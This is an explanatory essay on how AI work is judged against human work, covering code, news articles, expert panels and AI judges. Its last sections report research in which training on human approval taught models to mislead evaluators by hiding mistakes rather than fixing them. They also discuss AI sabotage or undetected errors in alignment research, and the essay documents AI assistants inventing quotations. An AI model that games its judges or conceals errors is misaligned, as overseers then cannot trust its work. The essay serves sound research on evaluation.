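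Acceptance is therefore strongest as a standard when an independent maintainer decides, with access to good tests and measurements. The standard also needs to account for the reviewer's time, because a maintainer who merges a patch after five exhausting rounds may have preferred to write it alone. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

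### Telling AI code from human code

A panel could run an indistinguishability test on code much as it would on ghost stories. The organisers could take recent pull requests, have an AI resolve the same issues, and ask experienced programmers to pick out the AI's patches. Besides the usual blinding, they would need to run all the code through the same formatting software and decide how much of it to show the judges. The human patches in METR's sample changed about 17 lines on average, which gives a judge far less evidence than a whole program would.

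The closest studies mostly use student work. In *A comparison of Human, GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 Performance* (Yeadon, Testrow and Peach, 2024), three markers graded 50 student and 50 AI submissions for a university physics course without knowing which were which. They identified the source correctly 85.3% of the time and gave the students higher marks, so the AI's work was neither as good as the students' nor indistinguishable from it.

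In *Student Mastery or AI Deception?* (2023), instructors and teaching assistants caught 69% of AI solutions to programming assignments and wrongly accused 22% of the students. By the signal detection formula, they would have identified the AI's solution about 82% of the time if they had compared one AI solution with one student solution. One clue was that the AI's solutions looked too professional and consistent for beginners, a difference in the AI's favour.

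*BEAGLE* (2026) describes a system that imitates the mistakes and detours of students as they program. Participants had trouble telling it from real students, and graduate students and professionals did no better than beginners. Some clues helped, such as long explanatory comments, which real students rarely write during a timed task. But BEAGLE was built to resemble learners, so its success is weak evidence of whether an AI can write good software.

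None of these studies tested whether maintainers can tell that a current model wrote a patch to a large project. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026) found AI code about as readable overall as human code, but with different kinds of readability problems. An experienced reviewer could learn to recognise AI code by those problems without thinking it any worse than human code.

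For most software, it would matter little if people could tell that an AI wrote the code. Users never see the code, and it behaves the same way whoever wrote it. A maintainer can run, measure and change it. Listeners may care who is expressing the feeling in a song or poem, but few people want code to express feelings. If a maintainer knows that an AI wrote a patch and merges it after a careful review, the AI has done the task, even if AI-written patches are detected every time.

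Hiding the code's author from reviewers can still make the review fairer. *Automatic Bias Detection in Source Code Review* (2025) describes an experiment in which reviewers admitted a bias against "computer generated" code and called it too complex, although humans had written it. This bias may be fading. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026), each participant reviewed four pieces of code with randomly assigned labels for the author's seniority and use of AI. The seniority label biased the ratings, but the AI label did not.

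Maintainers also have practical reasons to ask whether a contributor used AI. *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (Carter, 2026) reports a Linux Foundation survey in which maintainers estimated that a quarter of incoming pull requests were low-quality AI submissions. About 35% of projects have a policy allowing AI-assisted work, and 10% ban it. According to Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026), the policies mostly require contributors to disclose their use of AI and take responsibility for checking the result. A project with more submissions than it can review may reasonably consider AI use when deciding what to read first.

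But whether a submission was written with AI is an unreliable guide to its quality. In 2025 Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, described the project as overwhelmed by worthless AI-written security reports. By April 2026 he said that those had stopped, and that curl was receiving more and more very good reports, nearly all written with AI's help.

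## News: passing as a journalist's work and being accurate

A news article describes events, so many of its claims are either right or wrong. For example, the minutes of a council meeting would show whether the council voted 7 to 4 to close a library, as an article reported. Judging the quality of the writing, or whether the vote deserved the front page, is subjective. News is therefore a mixed task, like translation. But most news readers have nothing to compare an article with, whereas anyone who knows both languages can compare a translation with its source.

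### Articles written from data

The first experiments on readers tested programs that turn structured data, such as sports results, into short reports. American Journalism Review's *Robot Reporters or Human Journalists* (2014) cites a paper by Swedish media researcher Christer Clerwall as the only earlier study that its writers knew of on how credible people find such reports. According to the Tow Center's *For News Consumers*, communication students could not tell automated articles from human-written ones and found the automated ones somewhat more credible.

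Graefe and colleagues (2018) varied both the real author of articles and the author named on the page, to separate the effect of the writing from the effect of the label. Each of 986 people rated two articles for credibility, readability and journalistic expertise. They gave slightly better ratings to articles credited to a human, whoever had written them. The real author made more difference. Readers rated the computer's articles higher for credibility and expertise but lower for readability.

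Ratings also depended on how many articles people read. In Haim and Graefe's *Automated News Better than expected?*, participants who read a single article rated human and automated work about the same. Those who read one of each preferred the human article for readability and the automated one for credibility. Across 12 such studies with 4,473 participants, readers found the two kinds equally credible but the human articles much more readable.

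A credibility rating measures how believable an article seems. These programs had a good chance of also being accurate, because they took facts from a database and put them into sentences that people had largely written in advance. Language models write much better prose, but the prose doesn't guarantee that its claims are factual.

### Untrained readers and language models

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the 2020 paper that introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3, reported that readers could tell whether GPT-3 or a person had written a news article about 52% of the time. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) found a similar result. The researchers gave GPT-3 three complete articles as examples, along with the headline and first sentence of a real local news story, and had it write the rest. They cut every passage at the first sentence ending after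 100 words. Each of 130 crowd workers read five passages, some by people and some by GPT-3, and rated them on a four-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated".

The workers were right about 51% of the time. Another group, who read articles by the older model GPT-2, were right 57% of the time. If we treat the 650 judgments on GPT-3 as independent, the 90% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 54%, which fits inside a margin of 45% to 55%. Most claims of indistinguishability have weaker support, but this one covers only crowd workers reading about 100 words. The workers also called roughly two thirds of the passages human, and that bias can hide some ability to tell human and AI writing apart.

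Clark and colleagues looked at 150 of the explanations people gave for their verdicts on GPT-3's news, stories and recipes. Comments on form, such as spelling and tone, were nearly twice as common as comments on content. People disagreed about whether features such as formality pointed to a human or a machine. Short training helped only a little. The best method, three practice passages with the answers explained, raised overall accuracy to 55%, but accuracy on news rose by only about two points.

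GPT-3 had no information about the event beyond the headline and first sentence, so it had to make up most of what followed. No reporting supported any name, figure or quotation it added. The readers could not check these details, and doing so was not part of their task.

*Can Humans Tell?* (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models and collected 2,318 judgments. Readers rated human and machine text almost equally likely, on average, to come from a machine. The paper relies on a non-significant test, but the difference was so small (0.04 standard deviations) that, if the judgments were independent, the data would rule out readers picking the machine text from a human-machine pair much more than 53% of the time. However, the reported counts are inconsistent, because 1,054 participants who each judged at least five items would have made at least 5,270 judgments. People who said they were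 familiar with fake news judged the source more accurately, so some readers may be better at this than the average suggests.

### Readers who know the style

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, looked for skilled readers. They took 150 articles of under 1,000 words from eight American publications, including the Associated Press, the *New York Times* and several magazines. They had an AI model write its own version of each article from the title, subtitle, approximate length and name of the publication. Annotators read the 300 articles in random order, without knowing that they came in pairs, and labelled each as human or AI.

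On the first 60 articles, four people who rarely used AI for writing identified 57% of the AI articles and wrongly labelled about 52% of the human ones as AI, which is close to guessing. They still rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average. Five people who often used AI for writing identified 93% and wrongly labelled about 3%. By the signal detection formula, the first group would pick out the AI's article in about 53% of pairs and the second in about 99%.

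The five frequent users, whom the researchers call experts, then judged the other 240 articles. The table gives their results for all 300.

| | AI articles identified | Human articles wrongly called AI |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 97% | 7% |
| Expert 2 | 88% | 12% |
| Expert 3 | 59% | 2% |
| Expert 4 | 97% | 6% |
| Expert 5 | 93% | 1% |
| Majority vote | 99% | 0% |

The majority vote was wrong about only one article, which was written by OpenAI's o1-pro. The vote beat every individual because the experts noticed different things and so made different mistakes. Expert 3 took informal language as a sign of a human writer, and failed to identify as AI-written any of the 30 articles that o1-pro had written with instructions to sound human. Russell and her co-authors found the first expert by noticing an outstanding score, then recruited four people with similar experience. The results therefore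 show what is possible, not what a typical heavy user of AI can do.

The experts had to explain every verdict. They mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36%, grammar and punctuation in 25%, originality in 24% and quotations in 22%. They had learned that the models of the time overused words such as "testament" and "crucial", often listed things in threes, and ended with vague optimism. One expert noticed that people quoted in AI articles all sounded like the rest of the article. Human reporters stuck to "says", while the models tended to use "notes" or "explains". The non-experts looked for the wrong signs. They suspected any unusual word or neutral tone, and expected humans to have better grammar.

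Some of these habits are easiest to see across a whole collection of articles. About two thirds of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet included someone named Emily or Sarah, much like the imaginary ghost stories full of Elenas. Only one of the five experts noticed the repeated names.

The researchers did not investigate factual accuracy, because it was not an important clue for the experts. A group of readers can therefore identify almost every AI article without checking any facts. A developer could also remove the writing patterns that readers recognize, which would make the articles much harder to detect but no more accurate. The study used models from 2024, and later models may already lack some of those patterns.

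### AI text in published newspapers

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 186,507 articles published on the websites of 1,528 American newspapers between June and September 2025. Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, classed 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing. The share was 9.3% at papers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones. Among topics, weather had the highest share, at 28%.

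Employees of Pangram's maker co-wrote the study, so the detector's error rate needs an independent check. In one check, Pangram flagged five of 5,029 opinion pieces (0.1%) published before ChatGPT existed (before December 2022). At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 190 articles in the main collection, where it flagged 17,059. Local news may produce more false alarms than opinion pieces in national papers, but the rate would have to be many times higher to explain the result. A second detector, GPTZero, agreed with Pangram on 98% of a sample that Pangram labeled human and 78% of a sample it labeled AI. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) cites a separate analysis of more than 40,000 news articles with several detectors, which also found the heaviest AI use in local and college outlets.

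Readers had little chance of knowing that AI had helped to write the articles. In a sample of 200 flagged articles from different newspapers, only seven disclosed it. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that an average of 24% of respondents in nine countries had seen a label on AI-made content in the past week, but that figure isn't limited to newspaper articles.

Publication in a newspaper was not good evidence of these articles' quality, unlike a careful maintainer's acceptance of code. The researchers checked 100 articles that Pangram had classed as AI-generated and 100 it had classed as human. They found at least one made-up claim in 41 of the AI articles and 5 of the human ones. Typical errors were invented quotations, wrong statistics and wrong dates. With samples of this size, the true rates could be about 32% to 51% for the AI articles and 2% to 11% for the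 human ones, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

The AI may not be responsible for the whole gap. Flagged articles come more often from small papers, which may have fewer editors to catch anybody's mistakes. Comparing AI and human articles from the same newsrooms on the same subjects would separate the two causes. Either way, the articles evidently seemed good enough to publish.

### The work behind an article

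A journalist has to find out what happened, check it, attribute it to sources, write it up and answer for it after publication. The reader experiments tested only the writing. In the studies by Clark and Russell, the AI worked from the headline of a story that a human journalist had already found.

AI can also help with parts of the job. *From Perceptions To Evidence* (2026), a study of Turkish news media, cites a survey in which about 40% of journalists used language models for headlines and translation, and a quarter used AI for social media content and news writing. A reporter who conducts the interviews and has an AI tidy the draft has still done most of the journalism. Detectors can't measure how often this happens because they analyze only the finished text.

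A person can answer for an article only if readers can reach them. Russell and colleagues found one outlet whose articles were all flagged as AI-generated and whose staff they could not trace. An AI could draft a correction for such a site, but someone the site had wronged would not know whom to ask for one.

The best-known evidence on whether AI can check and attribute news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. The study tested AI assistants' answers to questions, not articles they wrote. In 18 countries, 22 broadcasters asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions, such as "Is Trump starting a trade war?" They asked each assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Journalists graded 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, the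 separation of fact from opinion, and whether the assistant had added opinions of its own.

They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. That isn't the share of answers with wrong facts:

| Significant problem | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Any | 45% |
| Sourcing | 31% |
| Accuracy, including quotations | 20% |
| Missing context | 14% |

Sourcing problems include links that don't support the claim and answers with no source. Gemini had them in 72% of its answers, which raised the overall figure. The other three assistants had a significant problem of some kind in about 34% of their answers. Accuracy problems varied much less, affecting between 18% and 22% of each assistant's answers.

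Quotations are the clearest test of attribution, because someone either said the words or didn't. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant errors in those quotations. When asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity quoted a city council spokesperson on the council's "measures to support" its employees. The quotation was not in the BBC article it cited, and the evaluators couldn't find it anywhere else. It sounds like something a council spokesperson might say, so a reader would have no reason to doubt it.

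The study didn't include answers written by humans, so we don't know how often the same journalists would find significant problems in their colleagues' work. The graders knew they were judging AI, and they worked for organisations that want more control over how AI companies use their content. But they gave specific evidence for many of the faults. For example, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis as the current pope weeks after his death, which any reasonable grader would count as an error.

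The results also describe the free assistants of mid-2025, so until someone repeats the study, 45% is a poor guide to what current systems do. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in its earlier study to 37% about six months later, even though the earlier study used paid versions of three of the four assistants. EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research regularly.

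### An invented quotation

Suppose an AI writes a 400-word article about the council's vote to close its library. It has the minutes, so it reports the vote and the savings correctly. But it also makes up a person and a quote from her: "'I learned to read in that building,' said Margaret Hill, 71, who watched the vote from the public gallery."

The organisers show 860 readers the AI's article and a local reporter's article on the same vote, and ask each reader to pick out the AI's. If 436 of them are right, the detection rate is 50.7%, with a 90% confidence interval from 47.9% to 53.5%. The whole interval is within five points of 50%, so for these readers the article passes an equivalence test with that margin. Some of them may prefer it to the reporter's because Mrs Hill makes the closure seem sad.

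An editor now checks the article before publication. The reported vote matches the minutes. To check the quotation, the editor asks who spoke to Margaret Hill, when, and where the notes are. There was no interview, the council has no record of her attending, and nobody by that name seems to live in the town. The editor rejects the article, as they would if a human reporter had invented her.

Both results are correct. The readers could not notice the difference that mattered because nothing in the text revealed it, so a larger panel would not help.

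A panel of people who are good at spotting AI would not show that Mrs Hill is invented either. They might recognise the article as AI-written by its style, but they would do so just as easily if she were real. They could also be suspicious of a genuine quotation. Russell and colleagues describe a newspaper article that Pangram classed as human-written except for a quotation that appeared to be AI-generated. A source had probably sent the reporter a statement written with AI, and the reporter may have quoted it accurately.

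### What a fair test of news work would include

A fair test would assign AI systems and working reporters the same council meetings, court cases and company results to cover, instead of giving them a headline to write from. Both would have the same deadline and the same access to documents, recordings and people willing to answer questions. The events would have to be new, so that reports of them could not be in a model's training data. If a person makes the AI's phone calls or chooses its sources, the organisers should count that as help and report it.

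Some of the assignments should be false leads, because a test of only true stories wouldn't reveal whether an AI admits when it can't confirm something. A good reporter who can't confirm a rumour tells the editor there is no story. The assistants in the EBU and BBC study declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, and the graders complained that the assistants seldom admitted to not knowing.

Everyone would submit their article with a record of where each claim came from. Fact-checkers who didn't know who wrote it would compare quotations with recordings and figures with documents. The EBU and BBC toolkit, published alongside their study, lists errors to look for, including false claims about what a source contains and an overconfident tone. The fact-checkers would also need a list, drawn up in advance, of the main facts a competent reporter should find, because an article without errors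 can still leave out the most important thing that happened.

The human articles need the same checks, since human reporters make mistakes too. Suppose 5% of their articles contain a made-up claim, the rate Russell and colleagues found among articles classed as human. If the AI's true rate is the same, the organisers would need about 235 articles from each side to show that the AI's rate is no more than five percentage points higher, with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power.

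A third group of articles, drafted by AI and edited by a journalist, would show how much the editing contributes. *Audience reception of news articles made with various levels of automation* describes an experiment with this design, in which 4,734 people in the UK each read an article that was manually written, automated, or automated and then edited. The three versions on each of the 12 topics used the same data and took the same angle. The experiment measured readers' perceptions. The organisers of a fuller test could also collect these ratings, as long as they reported them separately from the fact-checkers' results.

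The test should continue after publication. The organisers could send complaints about each article, some justified and some not, and see whether the system corrects the real errors and stands by what it got right. They would also have to record who made the final decision on each complaint. If an editor reads every complaint and approves every correction, the test shows that the AI can report under supervision, while the editor is still responsible for the news.

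## Whose judgment counts: laypeople, experts and AI judges

The organisers of a test partly decide its result when they choose the panel. Suppose 60% of ordinary readers prefer an AI's short biography of a chemist to one by a human, but only 20% of chemists do. A panel of 80 ordinary readers and 20 chemists would prefer the AI's version by 52 votes to 48. With 50 of each, the panel would prefer the human's by 60 to 40. Reporting the two groups separately avoids this problem, but the organisers still have to decide whose verdict matters for the claim they want to make.

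### The audience, the experts and the users

The case for lay judges is strongest when the work is made for laypeople. A pop song that listeners love has succeeded with its audience, even if a musicologist dislikes its harmonies. Laypeople are also easier to recruit, which matters for an equivalence test that needs 860 judgments.

But people don't always know whether they got what they wanted. Someone reading a biography wants the dates to be right but usually can't tell if they are. An expert can check them. Expertise is narrow, though. The chemists can correct the account of an experiment but may be poor judges of the prose, and the readers who were good at spotting AI news articles had no special ability to spot a false quotation.

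A third group is the people who have to use the work, such as the maintainer who merges a patch. They often know things that an outside expert doesn't. A café owner who commissions a menu may know nothing about typography, but knows which dishes the kitchen can make. Users also suffer if the work is bad, so they have a reason to look closely. Even so, the owner might accept a menu with a wrong allergen label, or accept a clumsy design from a free tool that they would have refused from a designer charging $500.

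### GDPval: experts compare two pieces of work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of professional work, which relies on expert judges. The test covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned real pieces of their work into 1,320 tasks. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the finished work, such as a legal memo, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. The main results come from 220 of these tasks. Half of the 220 take an expert five hours or less, but a few very long ones raise the average to 9.5 hours.

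In a blind test, experts in the same occupation received the request and ranked the AI's work against the human's. Each model attempted every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt. The blinding was imperfect because the researchers did not change the style of the work. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, for example, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

The best model at the launch in September 2025 was Claude Opus 4.1, whose work experts rated as good as the human's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. Ties count in the model's favour, so a model that was on a par with the human would score above 50%. If experts called 10% of comparisons a tie and split the rest evenly, for example, the model would score 55%. Claude did especially well on appearance, such as the layout of slides, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and getting calculations right.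 Judges who cared less about layout might therefore have put GPT-5 first.

The experts often disagreed. Patwardhan and colleagues count two graders as agreeing fully if they give the same verdict, half if only one of them calls a tie, and not at all if they prefer different pieces. Average agreement was 71%. Two graders who tossed coins would average 50%, so the experts achieved roughly 42% of the agreement possible beyond chance, about the same as the two imaginary teachers who graded history essays.

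Work that lost a comparison could still be usable. The researchers asked other experts to look at work by GPT-5 that had lost. In about 23% of ratings, these experts thought GPT-5's version was better than the human's. In about 29%, they called the work unfit for use, including 3% in which they called it harmful or dangerously wrong. In most of the rest, about half of all ratings, they described it as acceptable but weaker than the human's.

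### The Remote Labor Index: would a client accept it?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses a different standard. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI collected 240 projects, mostly by buying past work from freelancers. The projects include architecture, product design, video and game development. Each comes with the brief, the files the freelancer worked from, and the finished product. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200.

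Three evaluators compared each of the AI's products with the freelancer's and decided by majority vote whether "a reasonable client" would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. The evaluators were trained workers and subject experts taking a client's point of view, so their decisions only approximate what real clients would do. The researchers had first tried detailed checklists, but found that a product could satisfy the items and still fall short of professional standards.

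The best system at launch, an AI agent called Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects, or about six. The lowest-scoring system completed about two. All the systems clearly failed nearly every project, and the differences between them are too small for their ranking to mean much.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Experts in the occupation | Trained evaluators and subject experts |
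| Question | Which piece of work is better? | Would a reasonable client accept it? |
| Median time for a human | 5 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Agreement between judges | 71% | 94.4% |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5's score at launch | About 39% | 1.7% |

Nearly all of the work failed, so the evaluators could agree 94.4% of the time, far more often than the GDPval experts (71%), without agreeing on which products deserve to pass. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of the work at random would agree about 95% of the time. A separate exercise, in which the evaluators compared two AI products with each other, provides better evidence. Given three possible answers, they chose the same one 57% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and they chose opposite products only 6% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement on acceptance to fall as AI products become more complex.

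Both sets of scores are for models from 2025. Much stronger models have come out since, so neither 47.6% nor 2.5% shows how well current AI performs.

### Why the two tests gave such different pictures

The different questions don't explain the gap between the two scores. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its GDPval comparisons, and experts called about 29% of the losing work unfit for use, which is about 18% of all its work. If the experts had judged only whether the work was usable, GPT-5 might have scored around 80% on GDPval, even further from its 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index. This estimate ignores any serious faults in the winning work, but those would have to be extremely common to close the gap.

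Most of the difference probably comes from the work itself. The systems in the Remote Labor Index delivered corrupted files, an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one, and pictures of a house that looked different from one view to the next. About 36% of the products were incomplete. The successes were mainly in audio editing, images such as logos, written reports and code for interactive charts. GDPval contains many more tasks that end in an ordinary office document. Mazeika and colleagues argue that GDPval measures work common to many professions, such as writing and web search, and so shows how AI might assist people more than whether it can replace them on a whole project.

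A larger project also has more parts that can go wrong. If an AI has a 48% chance of doing each part of a five-part project well enough, and a single bad part ruins the whole, the AI's chance of success is 0.48⁵, or about 2.5%. The close match with Manus's score is a coincidence, and real parts don't succeed or fail independently. But the calculation shows that an AI can be about as good as a professional on short tasks and still fail almost every long project. In GDPval, too, the models' scores fell as the tasks got longer.

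GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both leave out some of the hardest parts of a job. GDPval's requests contain nearly everything the worker needs to know. When the researchers cut them to 42% of their length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what was missing. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require teamwork or conversation with the client.

The Remote Labor Index excluded types of work that evaluators couldn't easily assess in a web browser, including back-end programming, which is work on the parts of a website's software that visitors never see. AI systems are relatively good at programming, so these exclusions may have lowered their scores.

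### When an AI can replace a human judge

Expert judgment is slow and expensive. GDPval's experts took 109 minutes on average to assess a task for the first time. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 produces work 90 times faster than an expert, but if the expert has to check each result and redo the ones that aren't good enough, the work goes only 1.12 times faster than it would without AI.

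Many researchers therefore use a language model as the judge, but it may favour some kinds of work for bad reasons. OpenAI built an automated grader for GDPval that agreed with the experts 66% of the time, only five percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other. But the grader was based on GPT-5, and it agreed with experts less when it graded OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to evidence that models often favour their own answers, and they don't consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

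Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a way to decide whether an AI judge is good enough. An *annotator* is someone who labels or rates items. The test works as follows:

1. At least three people label the same sample of items, usually 50 to 100. The AI labels them too.
2. Set one person aside. For each item, measure how closely that person's label matches the labels of the remaining people, and do the same for the AI's label.
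3. Calculate the share of items on which the AI matches the others at least as well as the person does, and the share on which the person matches them at least as well as the AI does. Ties count towards both shares.
4. Test whether the AI's share is significantly greater than the person's share minus a margin, which allows for the AI being cheaper.
5. Repeat this for every person, and correct for having run several tests.
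6. The AI passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose three teachers and an AI mark 100 essays as "high" or "not high". We set the first teacher aside and compare how well that teacher and the AI match the other two. They match equally well on 80 essays, the AI matches better on 8, and the teacher matches better on 12. The AI therefore does at least as well as the teacher on 88% of the essays, and the teacher does at least as well as the AI on 92%. Calderon and colleagues allow the AI a margin of 20 percentage points when it is compared with experts, so here it passes easily (p ≈ 0.0003). They allow only 10 points for crowd workers, and the same labels would not be enough for the AI to pass with that margin (p ≈ 0.09).

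An AI can therefore fall further short of an expert than of a crowd worker and still count as a good replacement. This makes sense if the aim is to save money, since an expert's time costs more, but less sense if the experts are there to catch rare and dangerous mistakes. Calderon and colleagues suggest requiring the AI to win against more than half of the people when the stakes are high, but a smaller margin would address the problem more directly.

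The test also measures only whether the AI's judgments match the people's. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with fixed categories, the ideal AI judge would always give the majority's answer. If every teacher overlooked a copied paragraph, an AI that noticed it would lose points for disagreeing. The choice of people therefore matters as much as it would without the AI, and an AI that passes the test with laypeople qualifies only to replace a layperson.

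In the original experiments, at least one of six models passed on nine of ten datasets with at least one phrasing of the request. Success depended heavily on the details. For example, all the models passed on questions about the colour of skin lesions in photographs but struggled with questions about their shape.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) is a newer version of the test, with results for more recent models. It takes three human labels for each item, replaces one at random with the AI's, and checks how much the agreement within the panel falls. It measures agreement with *Krippendorff's alpha*, which is related to Cohen's kappa and uses the same scale, but also works for larger panels and numerical ratings. By default, the AI may increase disagreement by up to 10%. If people have an alpha of 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so alpha may fall by up to 0.04.

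Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets, and the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 35%. The figure rises to 47% if each model uses the best of up to five prompting methods, although picking the best method after seeing the results makes a lucky pass more likely. Every model they tried could replace a person at judging opinions in restaurant reviews, but none could replace a person at judging how persuasive a text was.

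The researchers knew the correct labels for one set of photographs. Nine combinations of model and prompting method were at least as accurate as the people, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that the test works for recognising objects, a task close to the determinate end of the continuum. It can't show that an AI is right on a task of judgment, where no correct labels exist.

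A pass means little if the people hardly agree with each other. The allowed margin grows as people disagree more, so in simulations an AI that answered at random began to pass once human alpha, which measures agreement among the people, fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets that record which AI output people prefer fell below that level.

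Omar and colleagues also simulated a panel made up of a larger and a smaller group with different views. An AI that shared the larger group's views usually passed, while one that shared the smaller group's views rarely did when the larger group dominated. If the chemists are the smaller group, the test would select an AI that judges like an ordinary reader. They suggest testing each group separately when the groups' perspectives matter.

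### Better agreement without a reliable judge

In translation, an AI judge can agree with people more than they agree with each other and still be a poor substitute for them. Researchers at Apple studied four AI judges using several sets of human ratings, including those from the WMT25 translation competition (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, October 2026).

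The WMT25 ratings provided 44 combinations of language pair and text type. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people significantly more than people agreed with each other in eight of these and significantly less in 20. The other three models did worse. Nearly all the agreement scores, including those between people, were below an alpha of 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

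This can happen, for example, if each person's marks have a correlation of 0.5 with the translations' real quality and the AI's marks have a correlation of 0.6. If their errors are unrelated, two people's marks will have a correlation of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 with each other, while the AI's marks will have a correlation of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 with a person's. The AI then agrees with people more than they agree with each other, but its marks account for only 36% of the variation in quality. A bias shared by the AI and the people, such as a preference for fluent prose, would increase their agreement further without making either more accurate.

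Almaghout and colleagues warn that the higher agreement doesn't show that AI can replace people, because the human ratings are so unreliable. An AI judge might still be better than one careless rater. But an organiser who needs trustworthy marks should first find better raters or write clearer instructions, since replacing one unreliable judge with another won't be enough.

The results for Egyptian Arabic show a different problem. About 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety, instead of Egyptian Arabic. An Egyptian reader would notice this in the first sentence. The instructions required both human raters and AI judges to give these translations a zero. The human raters did, but the AI judges gave them high marks for accuracy. As a result, the human raters agreed with each other almost perfectly, while the AI judges' agreement with them was worse than chance.

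AI judges can still help to check a panel. For English to Hindi and English to Thai, two rounds of human ratings hardly agreed, and Gemini agreed much more with one round than with the other. Almaghout and colleagues take this as a sign that one of the rounds had problems. Gemini's ratings don't prove which one, but organisers can use them to decide where to check first. They should then ask an expert, especially since Almaghout and colleagues cite a comparison of 11 models in which the AI judges' ratings were closer to non-experts' ratings than to experts'.

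### Training a system to please its judges

A panel's failure to notice some mistakes matters more if developers train an AI on its verdicts. Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. The judges notice 15 of the mistakes and miss the other five, so they approve 85 answers. If the developer rewards the AI for approval, it could learn to correct the 15 mistakes, which would bring it to 95 right answers, or to make them harder to notice, which would leave it at 80. The judges would approve all 100 answers either way, so the reward gives the AI no reason to correct the mistakes rather than hide them.

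A 2024 experiment suggests that training can make a model better at convincing people that its wrong answers are right, even if nobody intends this. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method that rewards a model for answers people are expected to approve of. People had a few minutes to check the model's answers to questions about a long text, or its solutions to programming problems. After the training, they approved more of the answers, but the model was not correct more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs.

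These figures show that rising approval doesn't prove rising ability, but we can't use them to estimate how often current systems mislead people, because the judges were short of time and the models are now old. Developers can check for the problem by keeping some tasks with known answers out of training and comparing approval with correctness on them.

For tasks of taste, there may be no gap between pleasing the judges and doing the task well. If training makes a system's songs more enjoyable to their intended listeners, the songs have improved by the standard that matters. The developers should still test the songs on new listeners, who may notice if the system has only learned tricks that the first panel liked.

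### Undetected errors in alignment research

The problem is most serious when nobody can check the answer safely. Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, apply it to plans for having AI systems do alignment research. In these plans, each generation of AI helps people judge whether the next is safe. One danger is that an AI might sabotage the research, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if no AI is trying to. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

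1. To decide whether a new AI is safe, researchers have to judge how well indirect tests predict its behaviour, and how to combine the results.
2. People's judgments on these questions are systematically flawed.
3. An AI trained on those judgments will make mistakes, especially ones that human reviewers are likely to miss.
4. Researchers can't rely on later experience to reveal the mistakes, because a dangerous AI may already be in use.
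5. So the research could convince everyone that an AI is safe when it isn't.

Combining results from several papers is difficult because they may share a weakness. Suppose ten papers each conclude that an AI is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten are wrong would be one in ten billion. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, and that assumption has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that they are all wrong is about 5%. A reader who treated the papers as independent would be far too confident, even if each paper stated its own uncertainty correctly.

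Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues think an AI's would be harder to catch. An AI may make errors that no person would, which reviewers wouldn't think to look for. Copies of the same AI are likely to share errors. AIs could also produce so much research that reviewers have to rush, and some of their arguments might be too complicated for anyone to follow.

The best reply is that safety doesn't have to depend on reviewers' approval, even though they will miss errors. Developers can train an AI on research questions whose answers are already known, then rely on the skill carrying over to new ones. They can have two AIs argue for opposite conclusions, so that a person only has to judge the step that decides the dispute. They can also make each AI only slightly more capable than the one that helped test it. Science has made progress despite many errors of judgment,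 and these methods might allow alignment research to do the same.

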